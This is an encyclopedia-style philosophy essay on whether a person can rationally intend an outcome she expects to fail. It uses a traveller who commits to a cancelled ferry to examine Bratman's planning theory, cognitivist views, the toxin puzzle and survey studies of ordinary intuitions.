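# Wishful thinking in intention: committing to outcomes one expects to fail

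## What it means to intend an outcome one expects to fail

In the philosophy of action, an intention is a commitment to an action or an outcome. Unlike a wish, it controls conduct, resists reconsideration and serves as a fixed point for further planning. People usually intend things they expect to achieve. A wishful intention is a commitment to an outcome by someone who believes it will not happen. Philosophers disagree about whether this state is an irrational intention or not an intention at all. Computer scientists who model agents using beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI models) have mostly written rules that prevent the state from arising.

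Suppose Mara is on the mainland and wants to catch the last ferry to an island. She believes the operator has cancelled it, but she intends to be on it anyway. She phones a friend and asks him to meet her at the island pier at nine, and she gives up her hotel room in town. If the hotel clerk asked her whether the ferry would sail tonight, she would still say no.

### From desire to plan

Toyoshima, Barton and Grenier, in *Foundations for an Ontology of Belief, Desire and Intention*, roughly define a belief as a state of taking something to be the case and a desire as a state of wanting something to be the case. They point out that both can last while nobody is thinking about them. Mara, for example, still believes that the ferry is off while she is busy packing. A desire need not lead to anything. In their example, a man in a cold flat wants to get warm but may leave the heater alone because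 he wants even more to save energy. Desires can also conflict without any fault in the person who has them. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes wanting to play basketball today and wanting to finish a paper today, while knowing that there is no time for both. It would be irrational, however, to intend to do both.

In the everyday sense, a goal is a desire that someone has chosen to pursue. Formal models add conditions. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another and require the agent to believe she can achieve them. If Mara thought the crossing impossible, the second condition would prevent it from being her goal, though catching the ferry is plainly her goal in the everyday sense.

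A person who forms an intention starts to arrange things. In an example from *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), someone who intends to lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow cancels other plans and makes sure the laptop is in the bag. Plans are intentions with more structure, and they are usually incomplete. In another example from the paper, a person decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring and leaves open the dates, the transport and the hotel. Over the following months he chooses a weekend, then the train, then the seven o'clock train.

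The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of deciding on the day. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it is often better done in advance, and people need to coordinate their activities with one another and with their own later activities. His example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he intends to take it, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without comparing its merits with those of the other options. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. If he decides on a cab at six, he will normally at least try to take one when he sees that it is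 six.

In Bratman's account, an intention has three roles. It sets problems for further planning, filters out options that do not fit, and controls conduct when the time comes. To play these roles, the intention also has to be fairly stable, because a plan that its owner reconsidered every hour would be little use for coordination. Cohen and Levesque later gave a logical analysis of these roles in *Intention is choice with commitment*.

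Mara's state plays all of these roles. Once she had decided to cross, she had to work out how to get from the pier to her bed, so she phoned her friend and solved the problem. She gave up the hotel room because keeping it did not fit with spending the night on the island. When the departure time approaches, she will pick up her bag and walk to the harbour. A traveller who expected her ferry to sail would do the same things in the same order. Mara lacks only that expectation, so it is hard to dismiss her state as a daydream.

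### Two kinds of wishful thinking

"Wishful thinking" usually refers to a fault in belief, and Toyoshima and colleagues class it among the cognitive biases. A wishful belief is one that a person holds because she wants it to be true, without adequate evidence. Mara would have such a belief if she wanted the crossing so badly that she persuaded herself the ferry was running, despite the notice on the operator's website. Her later steps, such as giving up her room, would be reasonable given that belief, and her mistake would lie in how she formed it.

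In the original example, Mara's belief follows the evidence. If she has made a mistake, it is committing herself to something that her belief rules out. A remedy for wishful belief would not help her, because better evidence that the ferry is not sailing would only confirm what she already thinks.

The two senses are easy to confuse because the phrase "wishful thinking" has a history in the debate about intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Intention* (2009) reports the philosopher H. P. Grice's objection to the view that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. On that view, a person who makes a decision acquires a belief about the future for which she lacked sufficient evidence beforehand, which Grice called "licensed wishful thinking". His worry was about wishful belief, and Mara has made her decision without acquiring such a belief.

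Mara isn't merely hoping, either. Speaks (2004) observes in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* that it is not irrational to hope for something one believes will not happen. Mara could hope that the operator will change its mind while lying in her hotel bed, and that hope wouldn't require anyone to drive to a pier.

### Grades of pessimism

A person who expects to fail may be in any of several states of mind, and it matters which. The four versions of Mara below are ordered from most to least pessimistic.

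- She believes that catching the ferry is impossible. The only boat is in dry dock with its engine on the workshop floor.
- She believes that it will not happen, although it could. The boat and crew are at the quay and the operator could still reverse the cancellation, but she is sure that it won't.
- She thinks it unlikely. There is a gale warning, the operator cancels most sailings in such weather, and she has heard nothing definite.
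- She has no view. She has not seen a forecast and has formed no opinion either way.

The Mara who gave up her hotel room believes only that her intended outcome will not happen. Most writers are stricter about outcomes the agent believes are impossible. According to *Intention*, Donald Davidson held that one cannot intend what one believes to be impossible. Bratman claims that one cannot *rationally* do so, and that anyone who comes to believe she cannot do what she intended has to reconsider. The difference between "cannot" and "will not" matters little in conversation but a lot in some theories. Rao and Georgeff require only that the agent believe some possible course of events leads to her goal, not that events will take that course.

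It is much more ordinary to think success unlikely than to believe that one will fail. Bratman describes a skilled player of a difficult video game who aims at a target but doubts that he will hit it. The player may intend to hit the target without any conflict between his intention and his beliefs. But there is no sharp boundary between thinking an outcome unlikely and believing that it will not happen. If Mara puts the chance of a sailing at one in a hundred, it is unclear whether she believes that the ferry will not sail or only thinks a sailing very improbable. The usual definitions treat belief as all or nothing and leave the threshold unstated. *Intention* describes this as a simplifying assumption, but it matters in cases near the threshold, where a small change in Mara's confidence could turn a bold intention into an irrational one.

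Whether Mara is committed to going may depend on why she expects to fail. There may be no boat, or the boat may be running and she may know from experience that she will stop at the harbour pub, get comfortable and decide to stay. Rao and Georgeff distinguish what an agent chooses from what then happens in the environment, and they insist that robbing a bank, trying and failing to rob it, and never trying are three distinct behaviours. Mara might likewise sail, reach the quay and find no boat, or never leave the pub. If she expects to find no boat, she can still be fully committed to going. If she expects to stay in the pub by her own choice, it is doubtful that she has committed herself at all, because she is predicting that her intention will not control what she does.

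A person can also fail to do what he intends through his own lapse, without changing his mind. Bratman imagines that he intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home, knowing that once he is on his bicycle he goes into "automatic pilot" and may well forget.

### Inconsistency and incompleteness

The cyclist neither believes that he will stop at the bookstore nor believes that he won't. This is intention-belief incompleteness, which means intending an outcome without believing either that it will happen or that it won't. Mara's state is intention-belief inconsistency, which means intending an outcome while believing that it won't happen. In casual speech, "I don't think I'll make it" can describe either state.

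Bratman claims that inconsistency is irrational but incompleteness need not be. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, credit this asymmetry thesis to his 1987 book, though its substance already appears in *Two Faces of Intention*. There Bratman places two demands on a person's intentions. They are weakly consistent if they fit together into one plan that she could carry out, and strongly consistent if she could carry out that plan while all her beliefs were true. The cyclist meets both demands, since nothing he believes rules out a stop at the bookstore. Mara meets the weak one, since the crossing, the lift from the pier and the surrendered hotel room fit together into one plan. She fails the strong one because the plan requires the ferry to sail and she believes that it will not. Bratman bases the strong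 demand on the purpose of plans, which is to coordinate action in the world as the planner believes it to be.

The thesis concerns only what is rational. Bratman allows that he might intend to stop at the bookstore while believing that he will not, and says only that he would then be open to criticism. Other philosophers tie intention more closely to belief. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler hold that intending to do something just is believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. On that view, Mara either does not intend to be on the ferry or has contradictory beliefs. Bratman also qualifies his demand with the words "other things equal", so it allows exceptions. Incompleteness can also be a fault for other reasons. If Mara has no view because she has refused to look at the operator's website, she is careless about her evidence, even though her intention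 does not conflict with anything she believes.

### Intending to succeed and intending to try

Mara's sister, a more cautious traveller, also believes that the operator has cancelled the ferry. She walks to the harbour anyway, in case there is a boat, but she keeps her hotel room and tells the friend on the island to stay at home until she rings him from the deck. She intends to try to catch the ferry. That intention fits her beliefs, because she fully expects to be able to walk to the harbour and look for a boat.

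Mara has planned her evening around arriving, while her sister has planned only on trying to. An onlooker might not see this difference as they walk, because they carry the same sort of bag at the same pace.

Bratman argues for the distinction with a second version of the video game, in which he plays two games at once, one with each hand, and is rewarded for hitting either target. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both. Suppose he hits target 1 in the way he was trying to, and so hits it intentionally. If that required him to intend to hit it, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he was pursuing both in the same way. He would then have had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, which would have made him irrational. Yet trying both games is a sensible way to pursue the reward. Bratman concludes that he did not intend to hit either target,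 but intended something weaker, perhaps to try to hit each.

Not everyone accepts this. *Intention* reports Hugh McCann's objection that the theory multiplies states that resemble intentions. It also reports a doubt, shared by McCann and David Pears, about whether a person who tries and fails has acted as she intended. If Mara's sister intended only to try, then on the empty quay she has done everything she set out to do, which sounds wrong. Speaks adds that anyone who thinks hitting a target intentionally requires an intention to hit it will probably think that trying to hit it requires that intention too, and for such a person, replacing an intention to succeed with an intention to try achieves little. These objections challenge the description of the sister as intending only to try. They don't support describing Mara that way, because she gave up her room and would have nowhere to sleep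 if she only made an attempt.

The same check works on less clear cases. Speaks discusses people who join a demonstration in order to influence public opinion even though they believe demonstrations never do. He suggests that, so far as they believe this, they do not really intend to influence anyone. That seems right for a marcher who plans nothing further, but less convincing for one who has already booked a hall for the supporters the march is supposed to win over.

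Logicians represent these states with accessible worlds, where a world is a complete way things might be. Mara's belief-accessible worlds are those compatible with what she believes. They differ on matters about which she has no opinion, such as whether the hotel has let her room to someone else, but the ferry does not sail in any of them. Her goal-accessible worlds are those in which she gets what she is pursuing, and her intention-accessible worlds are those in which she does what she has committed to. She is aboard the ferry in every intention-accessible world, so no world is compatible with both her beliefs and her intentions. The forgetful cyclist's beliefs and intentions are compatible, because he stops at the bookstore in some of his belief-accessible worlds and rides past it in others. Those of Mara's sister are also compatible, because she reaches the quay both in the worlds she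 believes possible and in those she intends. In Rao and Georgeff's version, each world also has a branching future, with a branch for each thing the agent could choose to do. A realism constraint (a formal rule that makes goals and intentions fit what the agent believes possible) then determines how closely the sets of worlds must match.

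## Whether a person can intend what they believe will not happen

Nobody would need a rule against Mara's state if nobody could be in it, and some philosophers think that nobody can. They disagree with others about what intending requires a person to believe. There are three main answers:

- The strong belief condition: a person intends to do something only if she believes that she will do it.
- The negative belief condition: a person intends to do something only if she does not believe that she won't do it.
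- The null view: a person can intend to do something whatever she believes about her chances.

The forgetful cyclist has no belief about whether he will stop at the bookstore, so he meets the negative condition but not the strong one. Mara believes she will not be on the ferry, so she does not meet the negative condition. She does not meet the strong one either, unless she inconsistently also believes she will be on it.

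### Intention as a kind of belief

Cognitivists about intention accept the strong condition, and Marušić and Schwenkler go further by saying that an intention simply is a belief. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, the sentence "I am going to fail this exam". A student who has not studied may say this as a prediction, while a classmate may say it because he has decided to fail, perhaps to impress someone. Marušić and Schwenkler think that both have a belief about the future, the first based on evidence that he will fail and the second on reasons that make failing seem worthwhile. They call the classmate's belief "practical" and identify it with his intention. Without this distinction, every pessimistic prediction about one's own conduct would count as an intention.

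One of their arguments starts from the way people express intentions:

1. People normally express an intention by asserting what they will do, as in "I am going to leave at six".
2. Someone who asserts something expresses a belief in it.
3. The simplest explanation of why one assertion expresses both an intention and a belief is that they are the same state.

They support this by pointing out that "I intend to go to Peter's party" sounds less sure than "I will go to Peter's party", just as "I believe that it is raining" sounds less sure than "It is raining". H. P. Grice had made a similar point with an imaginary conversation. A man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by then. His baffled listener tells him he should have said he intends to go if he is not in prison.

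Levy, in *Why Cognitivism?* (2018), disputes the first premise. People sometimes say "I am going to" when they have no intention to express. An unprepared student may reassure himself by saying that he is going to pass, and a five-year-old may say that she is going to be prime minister. Nobody concludes from the child's remark that wishing includes believing. A cognitivist can answer that these uses are unusual, and that "I am going to" is the standard way to express both intentions and beliefs.

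Levy then suggests that even the standard expressions of intention might not be assertions. Some philosophers think that saying "I have a splitting headache" expresses the pain, as a groan would, rather than reporting it. If "I'm going to get up" expresses an intention in the same way, it need not express a belief. Levy does not try to prove this theory, and its supporters have to explain why a statement of intention can apparently be false when a groan can't. Schwenkler points out in *Intention as Belief* (2022) that if he told you he would do something and then didn't, you could fairly complain that what he said was false.

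In the other reply, Levy grants that people express intentions by making assertions, but distinguishes what a remark entails from what it only leads listeners to expect (a conversational implicature). When someone says "I'm just going to get up", her listeners assume she believes she will. They may be wrong even if she does intend to get up.

Levy uses Moore's paradox to test whether intending includes believing. It is absurd to say or even think "It is raining, but I don't believe it". If intending included believing, it should be equally absurd to decide to do something without believing that one will do it. The forgetful cyclist seems to do this without absurdity. Speakers can also disclaim the expectation of success without taking back the intention, as in Levy's example of a climber who intends to scale a mountain but suspects that she might not make it.

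That example is less damaging than it looks, because the climber says "I intend", and Marušić and Schwenkler already take those words to signal something short of a full intention. Levy needs the sentence "I am going to scale this mountain, but I don't believe I'll ...", which does sound odd. Levy attributes the oddness to the listener's confusion over whether the speaker is announcing a plan or making a prediction, while a cognitivist attributes it to a contradiction in the speaker's mind. Both can explain how people talk, so that evidence gives little support to either. This is a bigger problem for the cognitivists, because they argued that theirs was the best explanation. In *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, Hauthaler (2023) also argues that Marušić and Schwenkler do not have the best explanation, partly because their view fails to account for some ways people express intentions.

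But none of this shows that Mara has an intention. Levy distinguishes "I don't believe I'll make it" from "I believe I won't make it", and defends only the claim that a person can intend to do something without believing she will succeed. Levy even allows that a person might not be able to intend what she believes she will fail to do.

### Planning on what one intends

Marušić and Schwenkler also argue from the way intentions guide planning. If Petra intends to be in Paris in February, she will arrange to meet her friends there rather than in New York, and will book a bicycle tour to Versailles. These plans make sense if she believes that she will be in Paris, but are puzzling if she thinks it is an open question. A desire to be in Paris, however strong, would not require her to book anything. Marušić and Schwenkler conclude that intentions guide plans as beliefs do because intentions are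 beliefs.

The philosopher David Velleman raises the same problem about other people's plans. If he has no idea whether he will be in Chicago on Tuesday, he asks, why should anyone act on the assumption that he will be there? Levy answers that other people rely on what Velleman tells them, not on his intention. Velleman can't rely on his own word in this way, but he may still believe that he might be in Chicago, or that there is a reasonable chance of it, and Levy thinks this is enough for tentative plans.

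Marušić and Schwenkler discuss a version of Petra who fears an airline strike and won't make hotel reservations she can't cancel. They infer that she intends only to fly if there is no strike, which is one of several ways they think an intention can be partial. This answer works for Petra if she books a refundable room. Mara's plans are not tentative, though, because she has given up the bed she expects to need. Mara is more pessimistic than Petra and has planned less cautiously, so it would be odd to call her intention partial on the evidence of her plans.

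If Mara intends to be on the ferry, a cognitivist has to say that she holds two contradictory beliefs, one based on the operator's notice and the other on her reasons for wanting to cross. Marušić and Schwenkler say that rationality requires a person to weaken or revise her practical belief when the evidence suggests that she cannot perform the action. People do not always do what rationality requires, so on their view Mara could still hold both beliefs.

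### Clark's two answers to one question

In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* (2020), Clark agrees that nobody can intend to do something without believing that she will do it, but denies that the intention is the belief. He compares the intention to a planet and the belief to its star. Something must orbit a star to be a planet, but the star is not part of the planet.

Clark's main argument uses a case that Sarah Paul adapted from *Anna Karenina*. Anna decides to end her love affair and thinks she will, but her passion is so strong that she will never even try. Clark says she believes she will end the affair but does not intend to, so a belief is not enough for an intention. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that the evidence against her intention is also evidence against her belief. She would probably give a different answer if her lover asked, and she does not treat the break as a fixed point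 in her plans.

Clark thinks that Anna lacks a real tendency to end the affair. In his view, she was never going to end it in the sense in which a pot of pasta was going to boil over until someone turned down the heat. He also notes that people do not call intentions false, even when someone who intends to sleep in the parlour ends up in the attic. Schwenkler replies that people would happily say this person was mistaken in thinking that they would sleep in the parlour.

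Clark's account of belief itself matters more for Mara. He imagines a boxer who asks herself whether she will go down in the third round. She can answer "receptively", by looking at her record against this opponent and trying to work out what will happen, or "directively", by considering the money a gambler has offered her to lose and deciding what to do. Clark counts both answers as beliefs because, if she concludes that she will go down and is still standing when the round ends, she was wrong about what she would do, whichever way she reached that answer.

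A person can therefore have two answers to the same question. The cyclist's directive answer is that he will stop at the bookstore, and his receptive answer is that he doesn't know. Clark concludes that the cyclist has the belief required for intention, so the case is not a counterexample to the strong condition.

Mara would then have a directive answer that she will be on the ferry and a receptive answer that she won't. This is probably the best description of her available to a cognitivist. She contradicts herself but isn't muddled, since she gives the hotel clerk one answer and her friend on the island the other. However, her directive belief does not make her expect a sailing any more than she did before, and she would still advise a fellow traveller to keep his hotel room. A critic could therefore fairly say that Clark has stretched the word "belief" to cover a state that other philosophers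 would call a decision.

### Requiring only that one does not expect to fail

Philosophers who find the strong condition too demanding often cite a case of Donald Davidson's, which Levy recounts. A man presses hard on a page, intending to make ten carbon copies. He doubts that the impression is going all the way through, so he does not believe he is making ten copies. But if he succeeds, it seems natural to say that he made them intentionally.

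The usual reply to Davidson's example is that the man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies intends only to try. Levy thinks "trying" is out of place here, because the man may know from experience that he can make the copies if he presses hard enough, and be unsure only whether he is doing so now. This is not very convincing, since people often say that someone is trying to do something when they can't yet see the result. The man's other plans would be a better guide to what he intends. If he has already promised the tenth copy to a colleague, he is counting on success, but if he means to check the bottom sheet first, he may intend only to try. Davidson's example does not include such details.

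The reply that a person intends only to try works less well for the cyclist. Richard Holton remarks that nothing blocks the cyclist's way to the bookstore, and stopping there would take no effort. Levy points out that if the cyclist may forget to stop, he may equally forget to try to stop. He then lacks the belief that he will try, which the strong condition requires for an intention to try. Marušić and Schwenkler reply instead that his intention to stop is conditional on his not forgetting.

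Both men are unsure they will succeed, but neither believes he will fail. Their cases therefore count against the strong condition but not the negative one, and they don't support the view that Mara has an intention.

Philosophers have proposed several versions of a weaker condition. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, in *Impossible Intentions*, contrast Robert Audi, who requires a belief that the action is probable, with Alfred Mele, who requires only that the agent not believe that she probably won't do it. Still weaker versions would require only some confidence in success, however slight, or a belief that success is possible. When the boat and crew are at the quay, Mara thinks a crossing is possible, so she can intend it if intending requires only that belief, but not on Mele's version. When the boat is in dry dock, she meets neither condition. The versions that mention probability have the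 advantage of explaining why hardly anyone would say that a person with one lottery ticket intends to win, however much she wants to.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) provides a more direct argument for the negative condition, that a person cannot intend to do what they believe they will not do. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it, because the money will be in your account by morning if you have the intention. The rules forbid tricks such as hiring someone to punish you if you don't drink. Most people feel they could not win the money. They know that by tomorrow afternoon they will have no reason to drink, so they are sure they won't, and this certainty seems to prevent them from intending to.

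Kavka concluded that people can only intend to do what they have reasons to do. Mele thinks the obstacle is the belief that one won't do it, and he supports this with a character called Ted. Ted knows that an evil genius tricks him into drinking any mild toxin nearby. He also never drops an intention without a good reason, and he doesn't mind whether he drinks the toxin by accident or on purpose. Ted has no more reason to drink than anyone else, but he is confident that he will. It seems he could decide to drink and collect the money. Mele concludes that a person can't intend to do something while convinced that she won't do it.

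This conclusion may not extend to Mara. An ordinary person in Kavka's puzzle is sure that she won't drink because she foresees that she will choose not to. Mara foresees the operator's choice, and her own resolve is not in doubt. The puzzle may show only that people cannot intend what they expect to decide against, which would apply to Mara if she expected to stay in the harbour pub.

### Setting out to do what one thinks impossible

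Supporters of the null view need an example of someone who expects to fail but still intends to succeed. Anscombe describes a man who is determined to hold out under torture, though he has no doubt that it will break him. Buckwalter and colleagues recount two more examples. Kirk Ludwig, in *Impossible Doings* (1992), imagines a driver whose car has a dead battery and is blocking in an angry neighbour. The driver tries to start the car to pacify the neighbour. Irving Thalberg describes a lifeguard who tries to revive a swimmer she firmly but wrongly believes has drowned. Each of these philosophers says that the person intends to succeed, and Ludwig says any acceptable theory of intention must explain how that is possible.

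Ludwig's driver is the easiest case to redescribe as someone who intends only to try. He wants to calm his neighbour, and for that he only has to be seen turning the key. He doesn't need the engine to start and has made no plans that depend on it. Ludwig could reply that a person can't sincerely try to start a car without intending to start it. But Bratman argues that trying does not require such an intention, using the example of a player who tries to hit each of two targets while knowing he can't hit both. Ludwig's example is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts Bratman's argument.

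The lifeguard is harder to classify. She wants the swimmer to live, and if he starts breathing, she has saved him on purpose. But she does not seem to plan on saving him. Her duty is to try, and she can fully carry out that duty while believing the attempt is useless.

Whether the man facing torture can intend to try without conflicting with his own beliefs depends on what he intends to try. If he expects to give in, he also expects to stop trying at some point, so an intention to keep trying to the end conflicts with his beliefs just as an intention to stay silent does. An intention to hold out as long as he can does not conflict with them. One way to tell which intention he has is to look at what he does before his capture. He is planning on breaking down if he warns his comrades to change their codes, and on staying silent if he tells them not to bother.

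Fred Adams has objected that the null view makes trying too easy. Ludwig (1995) defends the view against him in *Trying the Impossible*, calling it the autonomy thesis, and illustrates the objection with an example. If a person can intend what he believes impossible, it seems that Ludwig could try to fly across the Atlantic just by typing the summary of his paper. That is absurd, and Adams has a simple explanation, which is that nobody can try to do what he believes impossible.

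A less drastic explanation is that a person who is trying to do something may have to think that her movements are of a kind that would work under better conditions, but need not think that they will work today. Turning the key is the right kind of movement for starting a car, while typing is the wrong kind for crossing an ocean. Mara meets this requirement, because walking to the quay with a bag is how people catch ferries.

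Mara is a better example for the null view than the driver or the lifeguard, since she has planned on success and can't be said merely to try. But the more firmly a person plans on success, the harder it is to believe that she expects to fail. Anyone who saw Mara give up the room would suppose that she thought the ferry was running. A convincing example therefore needs separate evidence of what the person expects. Mara provides some when she tells the clerk that the ferry won't sail, and would provide more if she advised other passengers to keep their rooms.

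### What ordinary people count as intending

Philosophers in this debate rely heavily on intuitions about such cases, and psychologists have tested whether people outside philosophy share them. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, studied how people tell whether someone has an intention or only a desire. They gave college students sentences with a missing verb and asked them to choose the most appropriate verb from a list that mixed desire verbs such as "want" and "hope" with "intend", "plan" and "decide".

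Researchers found that people look at three things to distinguish an intention from a desire. Two of these are whether it concerns the person's own action and whether it results from reasoning. In a sample from newspapers and magazines, 98% of the intention verbs concerned the person's own action, compared with 63% of the desire verbs. When a sentence gave Carl a reason for making a large donation to charity, 97% of students chose an intention verb for it. Only 43% did so when Carl was still uninformed about charities.

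The third factor is commitment. When a woman had already given notice, 84% of students chose an intention verb to describe her move to Europe. The share fell to 41% when they read only that the move was for next year, and to 15% when it was a childhood dream for "some day". On this evidence, giving up a hotel room should make people more willing to say that Mara intends to cross.

Another pair of sentences bears more closely on belief. When a teacher says "Seriously" before telling her class that she will return their papers tomorrow, 80% of 206 students chose an intention verb to describe her. When she first says that she is not sure it will work, 47% chose an intention verb, and "hope" became the most popular single verb, at 43%. Doubt seems to make people less willing to speak of intention, but because the first sentence adds seriousness, a neutral sentence would be needed to show how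 much of the gap was due to doubt. The teacher is also only unsure, not convinced that she will fail, and nearly half the students still chose an intention verb for her.

Malle and Knobe say they have no data on whether people think intending requires belief. They predict that people would not ascribe an intention to someone who was sure she would not act. They also predict that if a driver believes her alternator is broken and her car can't start, people will say she wished to start it, not that she intended to.

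Buckwalter and colleagues later tested this kind of case in an experiment in which 540 American adults each read one of five stories, including versions of Ludwig's car, Thalberg's lifeguard and Anscombe's torture victim. The person in the story called an action either possible or impossible and then said that he or she would do it. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that the person intends to do it on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.32 when the person thought the action possible and 5.25, still well above the midpoint of 4, when the person thought it impossible. These averages cover all five stories, so they do not show what participants thought about the car alone.

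The second experiment used only the story of Sabrina, a physicist who believes a certain proof is impossible but says she will solve it anyway. Offered a choice between "does intend" and "does not intend", 62 of 66 people (94%) said she does. When another group chose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", only 32 of 69 (46%) said she actually does. In the third experiment, the researchers kept this wording but added a sentence in which Sabrina cancels all her other work to concentrate on the proof, and the figure rose to 49 of 60 (82%).

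The added sentence makes Sabrina much like Mara, because she gives up her alternatives for something she believes she can't achieve. Most participants said that she really intends it. This is good evidence that the ordinary concept of intention allows wishful intentions, contrary to Malle and Knobe's prediction. But participants could not answer that Sabrina intends only to try, which is the reply that matters most in the philosophical debate. Buckwalter and colleagues also warn that participants may not fully accept a stipulation that something is impossible. If they thought Sabrina might find the proof, they may have imagined that she thought so too.

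Neither set of studies settles what intentions are. Malle and Knobe set that question aside and study only how people use the concept. Their results count against philosophers who defend a belief condition by appealing to ordinary speech, but a cognitivist whose case rests on a theory of planning can reply that ordinary speech is imprecise. The studies also do not show whether Sabrina is reasonable. Buckwalter and colleagues suggest that people who declined to credit her with an intention may have been being charitable, because they thought such an intention would be irrational.

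### What depends on the answer

If the strong condition is correct, Mara has a wishful intention only if her beliefs contradict each other. Her mistake would then be a familiar one, and cognitivists use this contradiction to explain why it is irrational to intend what one believes will not happen.

The negative condition is usually the weaker of the two, since it lets the cyclist have his intention. It is stricter in Mara's case, because it excludes anyone who believes that she will fail, even if she also holds a second, more hopeful belief. Nobody could then break a rule against wishful intention, because such intentions would be impossible. But we would still need a name for whatever made Mara phone her friend and give up her room, and it would still leave her without a bed. Philosophers who refuse to call it an intention have to criticise it in some other way, perhaps as a bad plan or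 a reckless gamble.

On the null view, Mara intends to be on the ferry and believes she won't be, but her beliefs need not contradict each other. She may still be unreasonable. Someone who accepts the null view can agree with Bratman that she is open to criticism, but has to explain what is wrong with an intention that conflicts with a belief if the intention is not itself a belief.

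## Why intending against one's own forecast is thought irrational

Bratman thinks Mara can intend to be on the ferry while believing that it will not sail, but that she is irrational if she does. The norm she would break is intention-belief consistency:

> Rationality requires that, if a person intends an outcome, she does not believe that it will not happen.

This is a "wide-scope" requirement because "requires" governs the whole conditional. It rules out a combination of attitudes without specifying which of the two to give up. Mara could comply by dropping either her intention to cross or her belief that the ferry is off.

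A narrow-scope norm would always require people to give up the same attitude, either the belief or the intention, and both versions go wrong. If anyone who intended an outcome had to stop believing that it would not happen, Mara would have to disregard the operator's notice just because she had decided to cross. If anyone who believed an outcome would not happen had to stop intending it, Mara would have to drop her plan. That is good advice in her case, but if she had misread the date on an old notice, she ought to correct her belief and keep her plan. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, defends the wide-scope form of a related norm, means-end coherence, which requires people to intend the means they think necessary to their ends. Someone who realises that her end is foolish can abandon it instead of pursuing the means, without being irrational.

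So something other than the norm has to settle which attitude Mara should drop. Her evidence bears on the belief, and her reasons for and against crossing bear on the intention. Because the notice is good evidence, she will normally have to give up the intention. The norm applies only to attitudes she has at the same time. If she intends all morning to cross, hears of the cancellation at noon and drops her plan, she has complied with the norm.

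### Bratman's planning argument

Bratman derives the norm from the purpose of intentions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People form intentions about the future largely to coordinate their activities over time and with one another.
2. Intentions help with this as parts of larger plans, so a person should be able to combine hers into one plan.
3. Other things equal, a plan coordinates well only if she could carry out all of it.
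4. She has to carry it out in the world she actually lives in, and she has to rely on her beliefs about what that world is like.
5. So, other things equal and provided that her beliefs are consistent, it should be possible for her to carry out the whole plan while all her beliefs are true.
6. If she believes that an outcome will not happen, no plan that includes it meets this condition.
7. Rationality therefore requires her, other things equal, not to combine that intention with that belief.

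The forgetful cyclist escapes at step 6, which is Bratman's basis for the asymmetry thesis.

Mara's plan fails the condition. She believes she won't be on the pier, so by her own reckoning the lift she arranged is useless. Brunero gives the example of a writer who thinks one library book will help with his paper and another won't, so he plans to borrow only the helpful one. Someone certain of failure should regard every means to her end as useless, as the writer regards the second book.

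Mara's intention also led her to filter out the hotel room, the only option that would have given her a bed on the evening she expected to have. Her friend is harmed too, because he will drive to the pier to meet her even though she doesn't expect to be there.

Brunero adds that an intention normally settles a question, so a person can stop deliberating about it. It is hard to settle on something one doesn't see as a real option. Whenever Mara remembers the notice, she has a reason to reopen the question, so her intention will be unstable unless she avoids thinking about the ferry. Brunero uses these points to argue that people cannot intend what they are certain they won't do. If such intentions are possible, the same points are reasons not to have them.

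But suppose the hotel keeps a room free for Mara at no charge and her friend lives on the pier. Her inconsistency then harms nobody, and it is less clear why it would be irrational. *Intention* raises this kind of problem by comparing Bratman's argument with rule-utilitarianism, which justifies particular acts by the good results of a general practice. Perhaps the benefits of being consistent in general give Mara a reason to be consistent tonight. But then it is only one reason among many, and her wish to cross could outweigh it, whereas the norm is supposed to be strict. If the general benefits give her no such reason, she may still benefit from a habit of consistency, but it is unclear why she should follow it on an evening when it does no good.

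Bratman has more recently argued that consistency also makes possible a kind of self-governance that is valuable apart from its results. This might explain why a harmless inconsistency is still a fault, since a person who plans one evening and expects another is not fully in charge of either. A critic could reply that this only redescribes the inconsistency, and philosophers still dispute how far his answer succeeds.

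### The cognitivist explanation

Cognitivists can explain the norm without mentioning the benefits of planning, by combining the strong belief condition with the requirement not to believe both a claim and its negation. Mara's intention then involves a belief that contradicts her forecast, so she is irrational in the same way as someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't. Her mistake would be just as serious if she lost nothing by it, so the free hotel room is not a problem for the cognitivist. The explanation also covers conflicts among several intentions. In Brunero's example, a man intends to travel to New York this afternoon and also intends to travel to San Francisco this afternoon, while believing that if he goes to one he won't go to the other. On the cognitivist view, he has three beliefs that cannot all be true.

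The cyclist is a standard counterexample to the strong belief condition, and cognitivists often reply that he intends only to try. Brunero argues that this reply undermines their larger project of explaining practical norms. He imagines a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but is unsure whether he can. The man believes that he will lift it only if he intends to bend his knees, yet he does not intend to bend them, so he is failing to take a means he thinks necessary. If he intends only to try, however, he is not failing in this way, because he can try with straight legs, as he did last time. A cognitivist who defends the belief condition with this reply therefore cannot explain what the man is doing wrong.

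This objection concerns means, and it has less force against the cognitivist explanation of consistency. Mara's sister intends only to try, which isn't irrational, so there is no irrationality to explain. Mara has planned on arriving, so a cognitivist can still say that she believes she will arrive and contradicts herself.

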